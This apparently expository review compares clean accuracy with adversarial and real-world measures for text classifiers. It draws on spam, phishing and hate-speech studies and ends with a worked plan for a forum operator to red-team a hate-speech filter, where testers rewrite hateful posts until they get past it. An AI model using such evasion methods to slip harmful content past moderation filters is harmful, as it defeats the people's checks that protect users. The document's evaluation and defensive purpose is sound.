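Most inputs to most classifiers aren't adversarial, which is one argument for relying on clean accuracy. Clean accuracy also often ranks models correctly when their abilities differ widely, as Lunardi and colleagues found with reworded questions. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the attacks in adversarial tests may not resemble anything a real attacker would do.

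They reviewed research on defending classifiers, mostly of images, against small changes to the input. They ask what an attacker wants, what the attacker knows, which inputs the attacker can send, and who moves first. Together, the answers make up a threat model. Applying these questions to AdvGLUE's automated examples and to email spam gives quite different answers:

| Question | AdvGLUE's automated examples | Email spam |
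|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | Any wrong label | Getting an advertisement past the filter |
| What does the attacker know? | The surrogates, but not the model under test | Often only which messages get through |
| Which inputs can the attacker send? | Limited edits to a given sentence | Any text that still advertises the product |
| Who moves first? | The attacker, once | Each side responds to the other repeatedly |

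When an attack worked by changing individual words, Wang and colleagues discarded any example in which more than 15% of the words had changed. A spammer has no such limit and can write a message from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker sends unmodified inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. Based on average clean accuracy, this would take about five attempts against LM-BFF and 12 against the fully trained model. Clean accuracy therefore measures security against the least sophisticated attacker. They conclude that a defence that lowers clean accuracy should count as making the system less secure unless there is good reason to think otherwise.

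Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, takes a different view in the same paper. He argues that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. He thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

Some direct evidence suggests that artificial word swaps make poor attacks. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews that nine word-swapping methods had altered to fool a sentiment classifier. Participants correctly labelled 89% of the original reviews but only 72% of the altered ones, and they identified 60% of the altered reviews as computer-altered. They correctly labelled 86% of TextFooler's reviews but only 55% of those from two other methods, which is barely better than guessing.

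However, people's suspicion of a text matters only if someone checks it before it does harm. If a filter publishes posts automatically, a clumsy insult still reaches its target. Dyrmishi and colleagues also left out misspellings, reasoning that people notice them and spellcheckers can undo them. Yet Gilmer and colleagues cite deliberate misspelling as a common attack in real spam. Typos make up nearly a fifth of AdvGLUE's test examples, so the benchmark isn't entirely artificial.

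In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. The title refers to attacks that use a model's internal calculations to choose the most harmful change to an input. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples of this kind. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which looks for fake websites built to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and the others that the researchers examined used tricks known for decades.

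The phishing study is good evidence that attackers don't need sophisticated methods, but it doesn't support relying on clean accuracy, which doesn't measure performance on pages unlike the training data. The sample also leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely, because the company shared only pages the detector was unsure about. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that real attackers never use gradients, but *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, cites them for the lack of concrete evidence that attackers do.

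A classifier is also usually just one part of a system. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them inside larger systems. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The early layers block large-scale attacks, such as repeated probing, and only a few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. Good system design may therefore keep a weak model from doing much harm, but a robust model can't make up for a system that allows unlimited probing.

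### Equal clean scores, different behaviour

The main argument against relying on clean accuracy applies even without an attacker. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The developer gets one of these models more or less by chance.

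They trained 100 classifiers on MNLI by fine-tuning each of five BERT models 20 times. The BERT models differed only in their random pretraining seed, and the 20 runs of each model only in their fine-tuning seed. All 100 classifiers scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched test set, but their accuracy varied much more on tests designed to expose particular weaknesses. The table gives the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on some of these tests. Where a test has two versions, the table uses the one built from matched examples.

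| Test | Rank correlation with clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 0.40 |
| Irrelevant text that makes one sentence much longer | 0.33 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.18 |
| Added negation | 0.17 |
| Added words that reduce overlap | 0.08 |
| HANS | 0.07 |
| Antonyms | 0.05 |

Most of the tests also correlated only weakly with one another, so passing one of them gave little assurance about the rest.

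The 100 models' clean scores are all within one point of each other, so much of their ranking must be due to chance, and we would expect a weak correlation. The result is relevant to a developer choosing among finalists with nearly equal scores, but it doesn't show that clean accuracy is useless for choosing between very different models. The tests are also artificial, so the study doesn't show how much the models would differ in actual use.

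A classifier's adversarial score doesn't necessarily predict its reliability in use, since a fixed set of adversarial inputs can overstate robustness. Gilmer and colleagues report that stronger attacks showed 18 published defences to be weaker than their developers had claimed. A fixed set is still useful for comparing models on the same inputs, as long as nobody treats the score as a failure rate in use.

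### What benchmark scores are evidence of

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the concept to benchmarks for language models. With a team of 29 experts, they reviewed 445 papers that introduced such benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024.

Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some of the judgements behind these figures are subjective, and agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was only moderate.

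By these standards, AdvGLUE has good evidence for one part of its validity, because people checked that the altered texts kept their labels. It is a separate question whether its scores predict robustness in use, which psychologists call predictive validity. Answering it would require deploying several classifiers and comparing their AdvGLUE scores with their later failures, which the few-shot experiments did not do.

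Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure reliability separately from accuracy in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, calculate the share $\hat p$ of runs that succeed, and average $(2\hat p-1)^2$ over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, although both have an accuracy of 50%.

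Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models released over 24 months and found that accuracy improved considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly. Newer models' stated confidence matched their actual success rate better, and they broke rules less often, but their consistency stayed low. The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, and one had just 26 tasks left after the researchers excluded 24 with errors. The study also left out adversarial attacks, so its results can't show whether accuracy predicts resistance to them.

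For a text classifier, predictability is probably the most useful of the four ideas. If the classifier's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, the operator can send those texts to a person. Two classifiers with the same accuracy may differ greatly in how many texts a person has to review. Consistency is less of a problem, because a fine-tuned classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same text. The severity of errors also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and average accuracy counts them the same.

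### Hate speech on an ordinary day

Direct comparisons between test scores and results on real traffic are rare. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide one for hate speech. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from all those posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet. The researchers tested public hate-speech classifiers on these tweets, existing academic datasets, and HateCheck, a set of short test cases for known difficulties.

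Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks hateful posts above other posts, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

Much of this fall could occur without the classifiers becoming any worse at recognising hate. On average, only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful, and rare classes lower precision. Consider an invented classifier that flags 80% of hateful posts and 5% of all others:

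| | 30% of posts hateful | 0.7% of posts hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged posts that are hateful | 87% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 94.9% |

The classifier's accuracy rises even though nine in ten of its alarms are now false. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.3% accurate. So when a class is rare, an operator would learn very little from even a perfect prediction of accuracy in use.

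Rare classes are only part of the explanation. Of the 50 tweets that the best classifier rated most hateful in each sample, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. Classifiers also did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets resembled those on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76 across the languages and countries. One difference was that political hate was more common in the tweets than in most of the academic data.

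The ranking of classifiers changed too. In four of the eight languages, the best open-source classifier beat Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, on academic data but lost to it on the random tweets. In Indonesian, the open-source classifier led Perspective 90.2% to 65.5% in average precision on academic data but trailed it 3.5% to 11.1% on the tweets. These estimates are rough because each sample contained only 31 to 430 hateful tweets.

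Tonneau and colleagues tested two language models that worked from a prompt alone, and these generally did worse than classifiers trained for the task. The researchers did not test prompt-based fine-tuning on a few examples, and no similar field study appears to have done so. They also did not separate out posts by people trying to avoid detection, so we can't tell from their results how much evasion contributed to the low scores.

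### The evidence a moderator would need

Nookala and colleagues warn that researchers have begun to use few-shot prompting to detect hate speech and toxic language, where coordinated groups could manipulate it. Suppose a forum receives 100,000 posts a day, about 1% of them hateful. Its operator has trained a classifier with PET on 64 hateful posts and 64 others, and knows the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs and on a published adversarial set.

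The operator should first run the classifier on current posts without letting it remove anything. Say it flags 5,000 posts a day. Labelling a random sample of the whole traffic would be inefficient, because 2,000 posts would contain only about 20 hateful ones. It is better to sample flagged and unflagged posts separately:

| | Posts per day | Labelled | Hateful in sample | Estimated hateful per day |
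|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 80 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 190 |

On these invented figures, the classifier catches about 800 of 990 hateful posts, or 81%. It also flags about 4,200 harmless posts a day, which is a strong reason not to let it delete posts automatically. The 81% is uncertain, mainly because it depends on only four missed posts. Allowing for chance in that count alone, the true share could be from about 62% to 94%. The operator could narrow this range by labelling more of the unflagged posts that the classifier came close to flagging, and adjusting for oversampling them.

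Even the best public classifiers need a lot of human review. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that catching over 80% of hateful tweets would require people to review at least 10% of all tweets. Reviewing 1% of all tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most of the languages and countries they studied.

The 2,500 labels in this example are also about 20 times as many as the classifier learned from. An operator who can collect that many is no longer very short of training data, and could retrain on some of them and collect new ones for testing. Retraining may well help more than switching between few-shot methods, since LM-BFF's adversarial accuracy clearly improved only with at least 128 labels per class.

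Next, the operator needs to know how accurately the classifier labels posts by people who try to evade it. Suppose these people write 200 of the 1,000 hateful posts. Their posts are only 0.2% of all posts, so the mixture formula with Nookala and colleagues' averages would favour LM-BFF. But if the aim is to catch hateful posts, the relevant share is 20%, which would favour iPET. Nobody has shown that those averages apply to hate speech, so the operator has to measure clean and adversarial accuracy on hateful posts alone.

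A test against the operator's own classifier could work as follows:

1. Collect 200 recent hateful posts that the classifier catches.
2. Ask testers to rewrite each one so that it gets through, using any wording that readers would still understand.
3. Tell them only whether each attempt got through, which is what a real user would learn, and allow up to 20 attempts per post.
4. Have other people check that the successful versions are still hateful.
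5. Record how many posts got through after one, five and 20 attempts.

Testers should attack the whole system, including any limits on repeated posting. To compare two classifiers, they should spend the same effort attacking each, because posts written to fool one will make it look worse than the other. The operator should train several versions with different random seeds and labelled examples, then deploy one that has passed the tests. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that a retrained version could behave differently even with the same clean accuracy, so each new version needs testing.

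After release, the operator has to keep measuring the filter's performance, because both ordinary language and evasion tactics change. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeated testing over time, incident reports, and minimum standards that a system must meet before it moves from a trial to full use. User appeals can reveal harmless posts that the filter removed, but not hateful posts that it missed, since the people who wrote those don't complain. To find the missed posts, the operator still needs labels for a random sample of unflagged posts.

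Suppose evaders find a wording that works and post it 500 times a day. A daily sample of 2,000 unflagged posts would contain about ten copies, so moderators would probably notice the pattern at once. If the evaders posted it only 20 times a day, the sample would contain a copy on about one day in three. At that scale, reports from people who see the posts are likely to reveal the attack sooner than any sample the operator can afford to label.
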